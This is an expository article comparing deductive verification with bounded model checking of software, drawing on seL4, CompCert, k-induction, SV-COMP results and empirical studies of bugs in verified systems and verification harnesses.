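The two best-known results of deductive verification both come from proof assistants. One is the proof of seL4, a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware, so one bug in it can compromise the whole system. A microkernel leaves device drivers and most other services to ordinary programs. In July 2009, after about 20 person-years of work on the proof and its tools, the seL4 team completed a proof in the Isabelle proof assistant that the C code does only what an abstract specification allows.

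The proof uses three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification allows any ready thread to run next, or an idle thread that does nothing. The second, executable specification chooses the ready thread with the highest priority, and threads of equal priority take turns. To find the next thread quickly, it keeps queues that repeat information stored elsewhere, so the team had to prove that the two copies always agree. The C code implements the queues with pointers and packed bits.

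To connect two levels, the team defined a relation between the levels' states and proved that for every step the lower level can take, the upper level has a matching step that leaves the two states related again. This is the loop rule in another form, with the relation as the invariant. It covers runs of any length, as a kernel proof must. The team modelled user applications as able to change any memory they can reach in any way, so the result holds even when the applications are malicious.

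Because the specification describes exactly how the kernel responds to each request, the proof implies that the kernel never writes outside an array, follows a null pointer or overflows in its arithmetic, and that every system call returns. For the proof, the team established about 80 invariants, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory.

The step from the executable specification to the C code also exposed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and static analysis had found only 16 of them. Most were slips such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

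Later proofs extend to the machine code on some processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*. They also establish that one application cannot alter or learn another's data without authorisation. The Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the verification company Proofcraft completed these security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in 2026. Each proof holds for particular configurations, and none yet covers a kernel running on several processor cores.

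The foundation knows of no functional correctness defect in verified code since 2009. It has an interest in saying so, but it also publishes the defects found in unverified parts. Since the unverified configurations come from the same developers and contain bugs, the proofs probably account for much of the difference.

### The CompCert compiler

The 2009 proof was about C code, but processors run machine code, so a compiler bug can make a correct program behave incorrectly. Such bugs are common. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, researchers who tested C compilers with randomly generated programs reported more than 325 bugs and found that every compiler they tested had silently produced wrong code. The seL4 team later addressed this problem by automatically checking the compiler's output, while Xavier Leroy and colleagues verified a compiler, CompCert.

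CompCert translates a large part of C into machine instructions, and its correctness theorem, proved in Rocq, covers every program that it accepts. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, works towards the right statement in stages. The obvious one is that the source program S and the compiled program C behave identically. That is too strict, because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of an expression, and a compiler has to pick one. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result nobody uses, after which the compiled program no longer crashes. Leroy therefore settles on this condition:

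if S cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of C is a possible behaviour of S.

"Going wrong" means doing something the language leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. A behaviour includes whether the program finishes and everything it reads and writes, but not how long it takes or how much memory it needs.

CompCert's theorem rules out silent mistakes, but the compiler may still refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so testing has to show that the compiler is useful.

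Bounded checking could cover very little of CompCert's correctness theorem, which applies to every run, however long, of a program of any size. The proof uses induction on both program size and run length. For example, to show that the compiler handles "a + b" correctly, the proof assumes that it handles a and b correctly and then deals with the addition. CompCert works in a series of passes, each with its own proof. Correctness carries over from one pass to the next, so the 13 proofs combine into a proof for the whole compiler.

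So if someone proves that a C program meets its specification, the program CompCert compiles from it meets the specification too. The proof leaves out about a tenth of the compiler's algorithms, including those that assemble and link the final program. In 2011 the researchers with the random test programs spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert's development version. It was the only compiler they tested that they could not catch generating wrong code. Its developers have since turned it into a production tool qualified for safety-critical avionics, according to a keynote abstract for ECOOP (2026), a programming-languages conference.

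### When a proof fails

A proof can also fail when the program is correct. Suppose the programmer keeps the limit n ≤ 655 in the array sum but writes only the first half of the invariant, 0 ≤ i ≤ n. The solver can then assign i = 3 and total = 65,500, and the assertion fails if the next entry is 100. No real execution reaches this state, because three entries add up to at most 300. The verifier can't rule out this state because its only information about earlier passes is the invariant. A bounded check avoids this mistake because its runs begin in real starting states.

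The solver may also stop without an answer. Formulas that multiply variables together or state a property of every entry in an array can make it run out of time, and the user then learns only that it found no proof.

In *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, Reinhard (2024) concedes that a deductive argument often has to cover executions that cannot happen, and concludes that some correct programs cannot be verified. Lourenço and colleagues have a theorem that if a program meets its specification, invariants exist with which deductive verification succeeds, provided that the language for writing them is expressive enough. This seems to contradict Reinhard's conclusion, but the theorem takes every true fact of arithmetic as given. In practice, a solver has to prove those facts, and someone has to find the invariants.

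While proving that seL4's executable specification matched its abstract one, the team made about 500 changes to the two specifications. Roughly half fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest were meant to make the proof easier.

Tools can help users find out why a proof failed. Dafny reports whether an invariant fails at the start of the loop or after a pass through it, and marks the assertion or call that it could not prove. Users can add intermediate assertions to find the step where the solver gets stuck, or state a lemma that supplies the missing step. Many verifiers can also display values for which the proof failed. In the example above, a total of 65,500 after three entries makes it fairly obvious that the invariant lacks a limit on the total. SPARK, a verifier for the Ada language, can also run the program on the values it has found to check whether the program really fails.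 In a proof assistant, the user sees the formula that remains to be proved and can continue the proof by hand.

This answer works well for someone who knows the tool and understands why the program should work, but less well for a programmer who only wants to know whether there is a bug. A deductive verifier may display values from a state that the program never reaches, whereas a counterexample from a bounded check is an execution that the programmer can replay.

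## The case for using both

A bounded check can miss an error beyond its bound, whereas a deductive verifier can reject a correct program if the invariant is too weak. Some researchers argue that both problems come from how the tools handle loops, and that the tools otherwise work in much the same way. If so, an engineer can choose how to handle each loop, or use one method to help the other.

Several tools already combine bounded model checking with deductive verification. But a proof about runs of any length still needs an inductive invariant, so the value of a combination depends largely on whether it can find one or only helps the user look for one.

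### Two ways to remove a loop

Lourenço and colleagues describe both methods as the same three steps. The tool removes the loops, gives each variable a fresh name at every assignment, and derives verification conditions from the result. Only the first step differs: a bounded checker unrolls the loop, while a deductive verifier keeps a single copy of the body and an invariant J. For the array sum, J is "i ≤ n and total ≤ 100·i", and the deductive version looks roughly like this:

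```c
i = 0; total = 0;
assert(J);
i = anything; total = anything;
assume(J);
if (i < n) {
    assert(total + a[i] <= 65535);
    total = total + a[i];
    i = i + 1;
    assert(J);
    assume(false);
}
```

An "assume" makes the solver ignore every run on which its condition is false. The last "assume" discards the run after the pass through the loop, so only runs with i ≥ n continue to the code after the loop. The same solver can handle both this version and the unrolled one.

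In a bounded check, an unwinding assertion treats any run longer than the bound as a failure, while an unwinding assumption makes the solver ignore such runs. Lourenço and colleagues prove that a check with unwinding assertions is sound, meaning that if it passes, every run of the program ends and meets the specification. A check with unwinding assumptions can miss errors, but it never rejects a correct program.

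No bound lets bounded model checking accept every correct program while also covering all of its executions. One example program starts with any positive whole number x and subtracts 1 until x is 0. The program is correct, but x can exceed any bound, so the unwinding assertion always fails. If an unwinding assumption replaces the assertion, the check passes at every bound but covers only values of x small enough for the loop to finish within that bound. A deductive verifier needs only the loop invariant x ≥ 0 to prove the program correct for every starting value.

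CBMC and Kani let users combine unrolling and invariants in one program. If the user attaches a loop contract, which contains an invariant, the tool checks a single arbitrary iteration of that loop instead of unrolling it, and still unrolls the other loops. An engineer could unroll a loop over a 16-byte key and write an invariant only for a loop over a message of any length. The loop with the contract also has the drawbacks of deductive verification, including counterexamples that no real run produces.

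### Induction over several steps

k-induction tries to turn bounded checks into a proof for runs of any length, using the property itself as the invariant. Gadelha, Ismail and Cordeiro, in *Handling Loops in Bounded Model Checking of C Programs via k-Induction*, describe how they built it into ESBMC. With I, T and P as before, and the states numbered from 1, the method uses two formulas:

Base: I(s1) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ … ∧ T(s(k−1),sk) ∧ (¬P(s1) ∨ … ∨ ¬P(sk))

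Step: P(s1) ∧ T(s1,s2) ∧ P(s2) ∧ … ∧ P(sk) ∧ T(sk,s(k+1)) ∧ ¬P(s(k+1))

The base formula is an ordinary bounded check of the first k states. The step formula describes k good states in a row followed by a bad one. It leaves out I, so the sequence can start anywhere, including in states that the program never reaches. If neither formula has a solution, the property always holds, because the first k states are good and any k good states in a row are followed by another good one. With k = 1 this is ordinary induction.

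A larger k helps because the solver has to find more good states that lead up to the bad one. Suppose a controller starts in mode 0 and cycles through modes 0, 1 and 2. Its code also has a mode 3, which no mode leads to and which would lead to an error mode, 4. With k = 1, the proof fails because the step formula has a solution, mode 3 followed by mode 4. With k = 2, the solver also needs a mode that comes before 3. There is none, so the proof succeeds without anyone having to write an invariant that excludes mode 3.

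If mode 3 could also transition to itself, the solver could repeat it as many times as needed for any k. Tools can prevent this by requiring all states in the sequence to differ, and Gadelha and colleagues' algorithm discards repeated states for this reason.

The array sum, with n ≤ 655, shows where k-induction stops helping. The property is that total + a[i] never exceeds 65,535. The step formula does not relate the total to the number of entries added so far, so the solver can start with i = 0 and a total of 65,500. The loop can then read k zeros, which keep the property true, followed by an entry of 100, which breaks it. Requiring the states to be distinct would not exclude this path, because i changes on every pass.

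The inductive step therefore fails for every k up to 654. It succeeds at k = 655, because the solver would need 656 passes to make the step fail and the limit on n allows only 655. By then the base case has unrolled the entire loop and proved the property without induction.

Adding total ≤ 100·i to the property rules out the unreachable starting state, and ordinary induction then succeeds with k = 1. A tool could add this fact itself if it could find it, but separate lower and upper limits for each variable would not be enough, because the fact relates total to i.

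Beyer and Dangl report in *SMT-based Software Model Checking* that many properties are not k-inductive for any k without an additional invariant. Practical tools therefore often run an invariant generator alongside k-induction.

Sometimes no extra invariant is necessary. Gadelha and colleagues describe a loop that counts down from an arbitrary unsigned number x while x > 0, followed by an assertion that x = 0. Unrolling it completely could take billions of copies of the loop body. But an unsigned number that is not above 0 must be 0, so the assertion holds whatever happened in earlier passes. For each k, their algorithm searches for a counterexample, then checks whether it has unrolled every loop completely, and then tries the inductive step. The user writes no invariants, though the inductive step did not support unlimited recursion or programs that manipulate heap memory (memory allocated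 while the program runs).

### When a bounded check covers everything

A completeness threshold is a bound large enough to cover every execution. For a system with finitely many states, one such threshold is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. If a run to a bad state visits some state twice, cutting out the part between the two visits gives a shorter run to the same bad state. A shortest failing run therefore repeats no state and cannot be longer than that path.

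In the correct design of the two processes that share a resource, the system can go from 00 to 01 or 10, and from there only back to 00. The longest path from the start that repeats no state has one step, so a bound of 1 is enough.

In larger systems that path can be extremely long. A 32-bit counter, for example, passes through more than four billion states before it repeats one. The longest path can also be far longer than the path needed to reach an error. If a system can jump from any state to any other, every reachable error is at most one step from the initial state, but a path without repeats can visit every state.

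Programs that accept data of any size have infinitely many states, and this argument may then give no finite bound. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety of Array Traversing Programs*, instead look for input sizes that are enough to check. They study loops of this form, where s is the size of the array and L, R and Z are constants:

for i from L to s − R: read a[i + Z]

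With L = 0, R = 2 and Z = 2, the loop does not run on arrays of size 0 or 1, so a bounded check up to size 1 passes. But the loop reads outside the array at every larger size. On an array of size 2, for example, it reads a[2].

In general, the loop runs only if s ≥ L + R. The lowest position it reads is L + Z and the highest is s − R + Z. A read is therefore outside the array if

L + Z < 0 or s − R + Z ≥ s.

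The second condition simplifies to Z ≥ R because s cancels out. If the loop runs, the size of the array doesn't affect whether the loop contains an error. Checking any one size of at least L + R is therefore enough to cover every size.

This argument uses deductive reasoning to justify a bounded check. Reinhard and colleagues derive the verification condition and simplify it until they can see how its truth depends on s. The bounded check can then establish that the program is safe, so they don't need to prove it by induction.

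For the array sum, the threshold depends heavily on the property being checked. The program reads a[i] for i from 0 to n − 1, so L = 0, R = 1 and Z = 0. The result then implies that checking an array with one entry is enough to prove that the loop never reads outside an array of any length. But the overflow first occurs with 656 entries, so checking shorter arrays cannot find it.

Completeness thresholds for parts of a program can be combined, and code that does not involve the array can be ignored. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, work through a program that sorts an array with bubble sort and then reads one entry. With the constants they choose, checking arrays of size 2 is enough. If the program also processes a list, the result still covers only lists up to the size checked, but the time saved on the array can be used to check longer lists.

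So far the results cover memory safety for a small class of programs, which do not allocate or free memory and whose loops follow simple patterns. Reinhard and colleagues simplified the verification conditions by hand. They also warn that a verification condition may be stronger than the program needs, in which case a threshold for the condition may not be a threshold for the program. Reinhard's dissertation a year later still describes the results as covering simple classes of array-traversing programs and leaves automation to future work.

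### Finding invariants with bounded queries

When a bounded check finds no error, the solver has proved that a set of short runs cannot fail. Interpolation can sometimes extract from that proof a fact that also applies to longer runs.

Beyer and Dangl use a program in which x and y both start at 0. While x is below 2, a loop adds 1 to each, and the program fails if they ever differ. One formula describes a run that makes one pass through the loop and then fails. Its first part describes the start, x = 0 and y = 0, and its second part describes the pass and the failure. The whole formula has no solution. An interpolant is a formula that follows from the first part, contradicts the second, and uses only variables that appear in both.

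One interpolant here, x = y, stays true after every pass, so it proves the program safe however often the loop runs. But "x = 0 and y = 0" is also an interpolant, and it stops being true after one pass. Beyer and Dangl assume in their example that the solver returns x = y. For the array sum, short runs would show that the total is at most 100 after one entry and 200 after two, but a tool is not guaranteed to generalize these bounds to total ≤ 100·i.

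Two of the compared algorithms use interpolants in different ways. Predicate abstraction collects facts such as x = y and works out which combinations can hold at each loop. If the result seems to allow an error, the tool checks whether a real run can follow that path. If no real run can, it uses interpolation to find new facts. The Impact algorithm attaches the interpolants directly to points in the unrolled program, which postpones some of the work.

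IC3, which Aaron Bradley published in 2011, avoids long unrollings. For each number of steps, it keeps a set that includes every state the program can reach within that many steps, and usually some that it cannot reach. If the latest set contains a state that leads to an error, the solver looks for a predecessor in the previous set. If there is none, IC3 removes the state, along with as many similar ones as it can. Otherwise, it tries to remove the predecessor first. A chain of predecessors that reaches back to a starting state is a real counterexample. If two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of the set, and it is an inductive invariant.

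A tool can safely try invariants from an unreliable source, such as a language model, because it checks each one before relying on it. A bad candidate wastes time but cannot cause the tool to accept a false property.

### Debugging a specification before the proof

Function calls involve much the same choice as loops. A bounded checker usually copies the body of the called function into the caller. A deductive verifier instead uses the function's contract, which must be strong enough for the proofs of all its callers and weak enough for the function itself to satisfy. Engineers often find out late that a contract is wrong.

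Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, in *Integration of Bounded Model Checking and Deductive Verification*, propose checking contracts with a bounded checker while the engineer is still writing them. They combine VCC, the deductive verifier for C, with the bounded checker LLBMC. VCC provides the final proof. For each function, LLBMC runs three checks:

- whether the function meets its specification when its callees' actual code replaces their contracts
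- whether the functions it calls meet their own contracts
- whether its precondition holds wherever other functions call it

Their example is a function that copies a queue without duplicates by calling another function, insert. The copying code works only because insert keeps the queue sorted. Suppose an engineer first proves that insert adds the item, but does not think to include the order in its contract. VCC then fails to prove the copying function. LLBMC, which uses the code of insert instead of its contract, finds no error up to its bound. This suggests that the program is right and that the engineer should strengthen the contract or the other annotations.

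Now suppose the engineer starts with the copying function and writes a contract under which `insert` always adds the item, but `insert` does nothing when the queue is full. VCC accepts the copying function anyway because it relies on the false contract, and the engineer discovers the mistake only when trying to prove `insert`. LLBMC can find the mistake at once because the actual code loses an item.

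Bounded checks can test loop invariants in the same way. Beckert and colleagues' translator turns an invariant into assertions before the loop and after each copy of its body. If someone wrote the invariant total ≤ 99·i for the array sum, checking one pass of the loop would refute it with an array whose first entry is 100. The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n would pass at every bound because it is true, but it is too weak for the proof. If the check passes and the proof fails, the annotations are probably too weak, though an error beyond the bound would produce the same results.

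The evidence for this workflow is thin. The prototype translated only a small part of VCC's specification language, and Beckert and colleagues had to write 19 lines of C by hand to run the queue example. LLBMC found the problem with the full queue before anyone had written a loop invariant, but it took 12 minutes, and the researchers wanted answers within seconds so that the checker could run while the engineer typed. They did not measure whether engineers finished their proofs sooner.

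### Comparing the algorithms

Competing tools differ in how they read C, which solver they use and how well their developers maintain them, so their results are a poor measure of their algorithms. In 2016 Beyer and Dangl removed most of these differences by running four algorithms in one framework, CPAchecker, with the same solver. They used 4,779 C programs from that year's Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), 1,320 of them with known bugs. Each run had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

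| Algorithm | Correct proofs (3,459 safe programs) | Bugs found (1,320 faulty programs) | Average processor time per correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | 649 | 375 | 29 s |
| k-induction | 2,116 | 366 | 79 s |
| Predicate abstraction | 2,007 | 318 | 49 s |
| Impact | 1,967 | 339 | 50 s |

None of the algorithms reported a wrong proof, and they raised only two false alarms. Bounded checking found the most bugs, but only nine more than k-induction. It also proved about a fifth of the safe programs by unrolling them completely. k-induction proved more than three times as many, partly because an invariant generator ran beside it on a second processor core.

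The averages hide large differences between kinds of program. k-induction proved a whole group of safe programs that encode state machines, none of which the other three methods could prove. It did much worse than the two abstraction methods on Linux device drivers, where the generator's invariants were poorly suited to pointers and complicated data structures. Bounded checking alone proved two programs with arrays and loops of limited length. k-induction should have proved these too, since it includes a bounded check, but it ran out of time while generating invariants. Beyer and Dangl concluded there was no clear winner. Even the best bug finder missed more than 70% of the bugs, so the experiment gives no reason to treat a bounded search as thorough when it runs out of time.

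The competition has since grown to 36,402 C tasks. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports on the 2026 edition, which ran 61 verifiers for C. A verifier earns two points for a correct proof and one for a correctly reported bug. It loses 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a wrong proof. For many tasks, a verifier that reports a proof must also supply a witness, typically a set of loop invariants, and earns the points only if another tool confirms the witness.

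The table gives the scores of five tools from SV-COMP's *15th Competition on Software Verification* (2026). The last two columns count only reported bugs and only reported proofs, respectively.

| Tool | Overall (maximum 60,609) | Bugs only (maximum 12,195) | Proofs only (maximum 48,413) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAutomizer | 31,472 | 5,835 | 25,637 |
| CPAchecker | 27,979 | 7,389 | 20,589 |
| Symbiotic | 25,471 | 7,833 | 17,638 |
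| ESBMC-kind | 23,964 | 5,232 | 18,732 |
| CBMC | 11,066 | −2,932 | 13,998 |

UAutomizer, which combines predicate abstraction with methods from automata theory, won overall for the fourth year in a row, according to the Ultimate developers' *Awards* page. ESBMC-kind, the version of ESBMC that uses k-induction, had the fourth-highest score. Symbiotic, which is based on symbolic execution, ranked first for finding bugs, and UAutomizer ranked first for proofs.

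CBMC's score is a poor measure of plain bounded checking. The organisers ran CBMC as an inactive tool, without support from a team and outside the official ranking, whereas active teams see preliminary results and can fix their tools before the final run. CBMC's score for bugs is negative because of false alarms, which a longer search would not fix. Bounded checkers with active teams did well elsewhere. JBMC, a relative of CBMC, won the Java category, and Deagle and Dartagnan took the first two places for concurrent C programs, where much of the difficulty comes from the many orders in which threads can run.

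The scoring also favours methods that can prove programs safe, since proofs earn double points and two-thirds of the C tasks are safe. On these tasks, tools that generalise beyond the runs they examine now clearly do better overall than CBMC's plain unrolling. The competition does not compare such tools with human-assisted proofs. Verifiers get 15 minutes of processor time per task, and nobody writes invariants or contracts for them.

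## What a passed check leaves unexamined

The competition's organisers know which of their programs contain bugs, so they can tell whether a verifier's answer is right. An engineer whose check passes usually has no known answer to compare the result with. If the program fails later, the failing run may have been longer than the bound, violated a property that nobody wrote down, started from an input that the harness excluded, or gone wrong in code that the verifier did not analyse.

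Advocates of deductive verification tend to emphasize the bound because induction removes it. People who rely on bounded checks can reply that most bugs show up on small inputs anyway, or that even a full proof leaves the other gaps. The second reply has considerably better evidence.

### Do most bugs show up on small inputs?

The small-scope hypothesis, usually credited to a 1996 paper by Jackson and Damon, holds that testing a program on every input up to some small size will find a high proportion of its errors. Size means the number of objects in the input, such as the nodes of a graph. For example, to test a program that recognises disconnected graphs, one would try every graph with up to three or four nodes.

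Researchers usually test the small-scope hypothesis by making many copies of a correct program, each with one small change, such as > in place of ≥. They run these copies, called mutants, on every input up to a given size and count how many give a wrong answer. Andoni and colleagues did this in 2002 for Java programs that handle complex data structures. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment for programs that state the rules a solution must obey and leave the search to a solver. Small inputs were often enough to catch every mutant.

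*Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021) reports a similar result for 31 benchmark programs. Medium-sized inputs gave the best results on 23 of them, but larger inputs were at a disadvantage because each run had only 60 seconds and a timeout counted as a miss. One exception was the tic-tac-toe program, whose board has nine squares. No array with fewer than nine entries is a valid input, so a test limited to smaller arrays checks nothing.

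*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) describes a tool that checks tensor programs, which compute with large arrays of numbers, one output position at a time. Of the 226 bugs the tool found, all but 13 showed up at every position sampled. The rarest showed up at about one position in a thousand, and a search through the positions in order had not found it after checking 9,083. These figures leave out any bugs the tool missed, which are presumably rarer still.

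Mutants are also imperfect evidence, because each contains a single simple mistake, and researchers disagree about how well such mistakes represent real faults. Nobody can turn the hypothesis into a general guarantee either, because Oetsch and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every size, whether passing all tests up to that size implies that the program is correct. With such an algorithm, we could decide whether any two programs in a certain simple language always give the same answers, by raising the size until either a test failed or the algorithm determined that the size was sufficient. That problem is known to be undecidable.

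The clearest exceptions to the hypothesis come from the limits of machine arithmetic. The array sum needs 656 entries to overflow, and the midpoint calculation in binary search needs about a billion. Jon Bentley published a proof of the binary search program in *Programming Pearls* and tested it, yet the bug went unnoticed for two decades (Bloch, 2006, *Extra, Extra*). Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, contained the bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

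A bounded check could find this bug within two passes of the loop, provided that the harness does not also limit the size of the array. Suppose the array has 2^31 − 1 entries and the key lies in the upper half. The first pass sets low to 2^30 and leaves high at 2^31 − 2, so on the second pass their sum overflows a signed 32-bit integer. If the harness caps the array at 16 entries, the check will never find the bug, however high the bound on the loop.

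The choice of property matters as well. Researchers trying to prove Java's standard sorting routine correct found that it could crash on an array of 67,108,864 entries. The routine divides the array into sorted stretches, keeps their lengths on a stack and merges neighbouring stretches. According to a comment in the code, each length on the stack should be greater than the sum of the next two. If the lengths are 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, the routine merges 25 and 20 into 45 and then stops, even though 120 is less than 80 + 45, because it examines only the last three lengths. Such violations let the stack grow longer than the programmers had allowed for, although only a huge array makes it overflow.

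A bounded check that looked only for crashes would have had to reach 67 million entries, but a check of the invariant could have failed on an array of 275 entries, the sum of the five lengths in the example. The small-scope hypothesis is therefore more plausible for programs whose engineers have written down their invariants, and people often choose bounded checking to avoid that work.

### What engineers check in practice

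Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage*, examined how open-source projects use CBMC and Kani. They found 1,602 candidate repositories and kept 457 after removing copies, tutorials and benchmarks. From these they chose 12 C and 12 Rust projects, favouring popular, mature ones with a range of uses. The 24 projects contain 2,005 verification artifacts, each a harness with its source files, settings and contracts, and the researchers ran them all.

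The results at first seem to confirm the worry about bounds. Among the 1,082 artifacts that set a numerical bound, the median largest bound is two. Because of how CBMC counts iterations, a bound of two is enough only for loops that run at most once. Only three projects use loop invariants, which would make a bound unnecessary.

All 24 projects use unwinding assertions, which fail if a loop could run past its bound. Of the 1,948 artifacts (97.2%) that finished within the time and memory limits, only two failed for this reason, so the bounds rarely cut off executions that the harness allowed. The bounds can be low because many functions have short loops or none, and because engineers limit the inputs or replace called functions with simpler models. When a harness caps the size of a data structure, as some of Amazon's did, the limit is in the harness rather than the tool's settings, and unwinding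 assertions cannot detect it.

The median artifact executes 98% of the lines it could reach. Coverage of whole projects is much lower and falls steeply as they grow. The projects contain between 35 and 12,570 functions, but the artifacts of any one project execute code in at most 264 of them. In a large project, then, nobody has written a harness for most of the unexamined code. Engineers also leave some properties unchecked. Only two of the twelve C projects check for memory leaks, a check that CBMC runs only on request.

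Executing a line is also different from checking what it does. A language model searched the harnesses for specifications that might not express what their writers meant, and one of the researchers reviewed its findings. Kolyakov and colleagues report errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects, and 34 of those harnesses passed. One of the errors is in s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the protocol behind secure web connections. The harness is supposed to check that two bytes, hi and lo, together make up the number that a function has stored:

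```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

C evaluates == before |, so the assertion combines hi << 8 with the result of comparing lo to the stored number. Whenever hi is nonzero, the combined value is too, and the assertion passes regardless of what the function stored. The assertion needs another pair of parentheses.

Another error is in the harness for x86_64, a Rust library for low-level hardware code. The harness is meant to separate addresses that should cause a panic (Rust's controlled crash) from those that should not. It tests whether the address differs from A or differs from B, which is true of every address because A and B are different. The run meant to show that ordinary addresses cause no panic assumes that this condition is false, so it passes without checking any address.

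Raising the bound would fix neither error. People who write specifications for deductive proofs can make the same mistakes, and so can language models.

### Putting known vulnerabilities back

Kolyakov and colleagues could not measure how many bugs the harnesses miss, because nobody knows how many the projects contain. In *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by starting with known bugs. They reintroduced 89 previously fixed memory vulnerabilities into four operating systems for small devices (FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT), mostly by removing the checks that had fixed them.

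Other members of the team wrote 73 harnesses for CBMC. They knew which functions to check and that each had a defect, but not what the defect was. Knowing that a defect existed may have made them more persistent than an ordinary engineer. They began with a bound of 1 on every loop and raised it only until the harness executed every reachable line. If CBMC reported a memory error, they either added an assumption to exclude an input they considered impossible or reported a bug. The median harness took 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run.

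| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Found by the original harness | 66 |
| Found after raising a bound | 5 |
| Found after including code from another file | 3 |
| Missed because CBMC ran out of memory | 10 |
| Missed for other reasons | 5 |

Of the 23 vulnerabilities that the original harnesses missed, only five lay beyond a bound. Four of those involved copying a string into a buffer of fixed size. Only a long string would overflow the buffer, but a short one executed every line of the copying code, so the harness writers had no reason to raise the bound. If they had also required every unwinding assertion to pass, they could not have stopped at that bound.

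Missing code was a bigger problem than low bounds. CBMC found three vulnerabilities once the team included another source file. Six others also needed an extra file, but CBMC ran out of memory with it included. Two of the rest involved sprintf, a standard C function that CBMC does not support.

Attempting a deductive proof would have exposed the five vulnerabilities beyond the bounds, because no true invariant can show that an overflowing loop is safe. For the nine that depended on another file, the proof could have used contracts in place of the missing code, but only if someone had written them correctly. Someone would also have had to write a contract for sprintf. So induction alone would have exposed fewer than half of the missed vulnerabilities. Good contracts might have exposed many of the others, but a bounded checker can use contracts too.

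The harnesses also found 19 bugs that nobody had planted, 17 of which were out-of-bounds memory reads or writes. By the time of the paper, maintainers had fixed five of them, all rated above 8 on a ten-point severity scale. None of the 19 was in FreeRTOS, probably because its developers had already checked the same functions with CBMC.

### Bugs in programs with a full proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three distributed systems that had machine-checked proofs. They studied IronFleet, which was verified with Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, which were verified with Rocq. In these systems, several computers keep copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent even when a computer crashes. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code and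 specifications and tested the systems under network and disk faults.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified research prototypes. None were in the protocols, despite a specific search for protocol bugs. The paper's comparison with mature unverified systems shows many protocol bugs in those systems. This is good evidence for the proofs, though it comes from only three prototypes.

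Eleven of the bugs were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's server, for instance, crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces, because its code treated the result of a single operating system call as the whole request. Chapar's proof is valid under its assumption of a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a network protocol that can lose messages or deliver them twice. A server could therefore apply an old update again and overwrite a newer one.

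Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's, for example, did not guarantee that each request takes effect exactly once. The other three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. Two of these could make the tools accept incorrect programs, one when incompatible libraries were installed and one when the operating system sent the verifier a signal.

CompCert shows the same pattern. The researchers who later failed to break its development version with random programs had found bugs in an earlier release. That release compiled the comparison −1 <= (1 && x) as false, although −1 is less than both 0 and 1. This bug and five like it were in an unverified part of the compiler that processes the source code before the verified passes begin. Two other bugs produced instructions containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor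 omitted the limit on that field. The assembler, which turns the instructions into binary code, rejected them, so these two bugs did not silently produce wrong programs. CompCert's lead developer responded to the reports partly by extending the proof to more of the compiler.

| System | Specification or machine model | Unverified code | Verification tools | Verified code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
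| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| CompCert | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

(The row for CompCert leaves out a handful of bugs that made the compiler itself crash.)

A more recent case among the 2,005 artifacts is mlkem-native, which implements an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. Its engineers use function contracts and loop invariants, as in a deductive proof. One contract covers a function that copies an array x into an array r if b is 0 and should otherwise leave r unchanged. The contract saves the old value of r for comparison, but r is a pointer in C, so it saves the array's address instead of its contents. When b is not 0, the contract therefore compares the array with itself, and a function that filled r with garbage would satisfy that part of the contract.

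A proof about a design leaves still more open, because programmers then write the code by hand. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by the software testing company Antithesis, describes bugs in several programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements. Raft has a formal specification, but these programs have no proof that their code follows it. Antithesis has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of proofs, though it also credits the specification with preventing far more bugs than Antithesis found.

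### What both methods have to trust

The trusted base of a verification result is everything that must be correct for the result to be reliable. For a deductive proof, it includes the specification, the assumptions about the network and the rest of the environment, the verifier, the compiler, the operating system and the hardware. MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on bugs in three distributed systems, adds that a specification can be too strong as well as too weak.

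A bounded check has almost the same trusted base as a deductive proof. The harness replaces the precondition, and models of missing functions replace those functions' contracts. A server checked with CBMC would still crash if its harness assumed, as Verdi's developers did, that requests arrive whole. The bound is the only extra assumption, and a passing unwinding assertion removes it.

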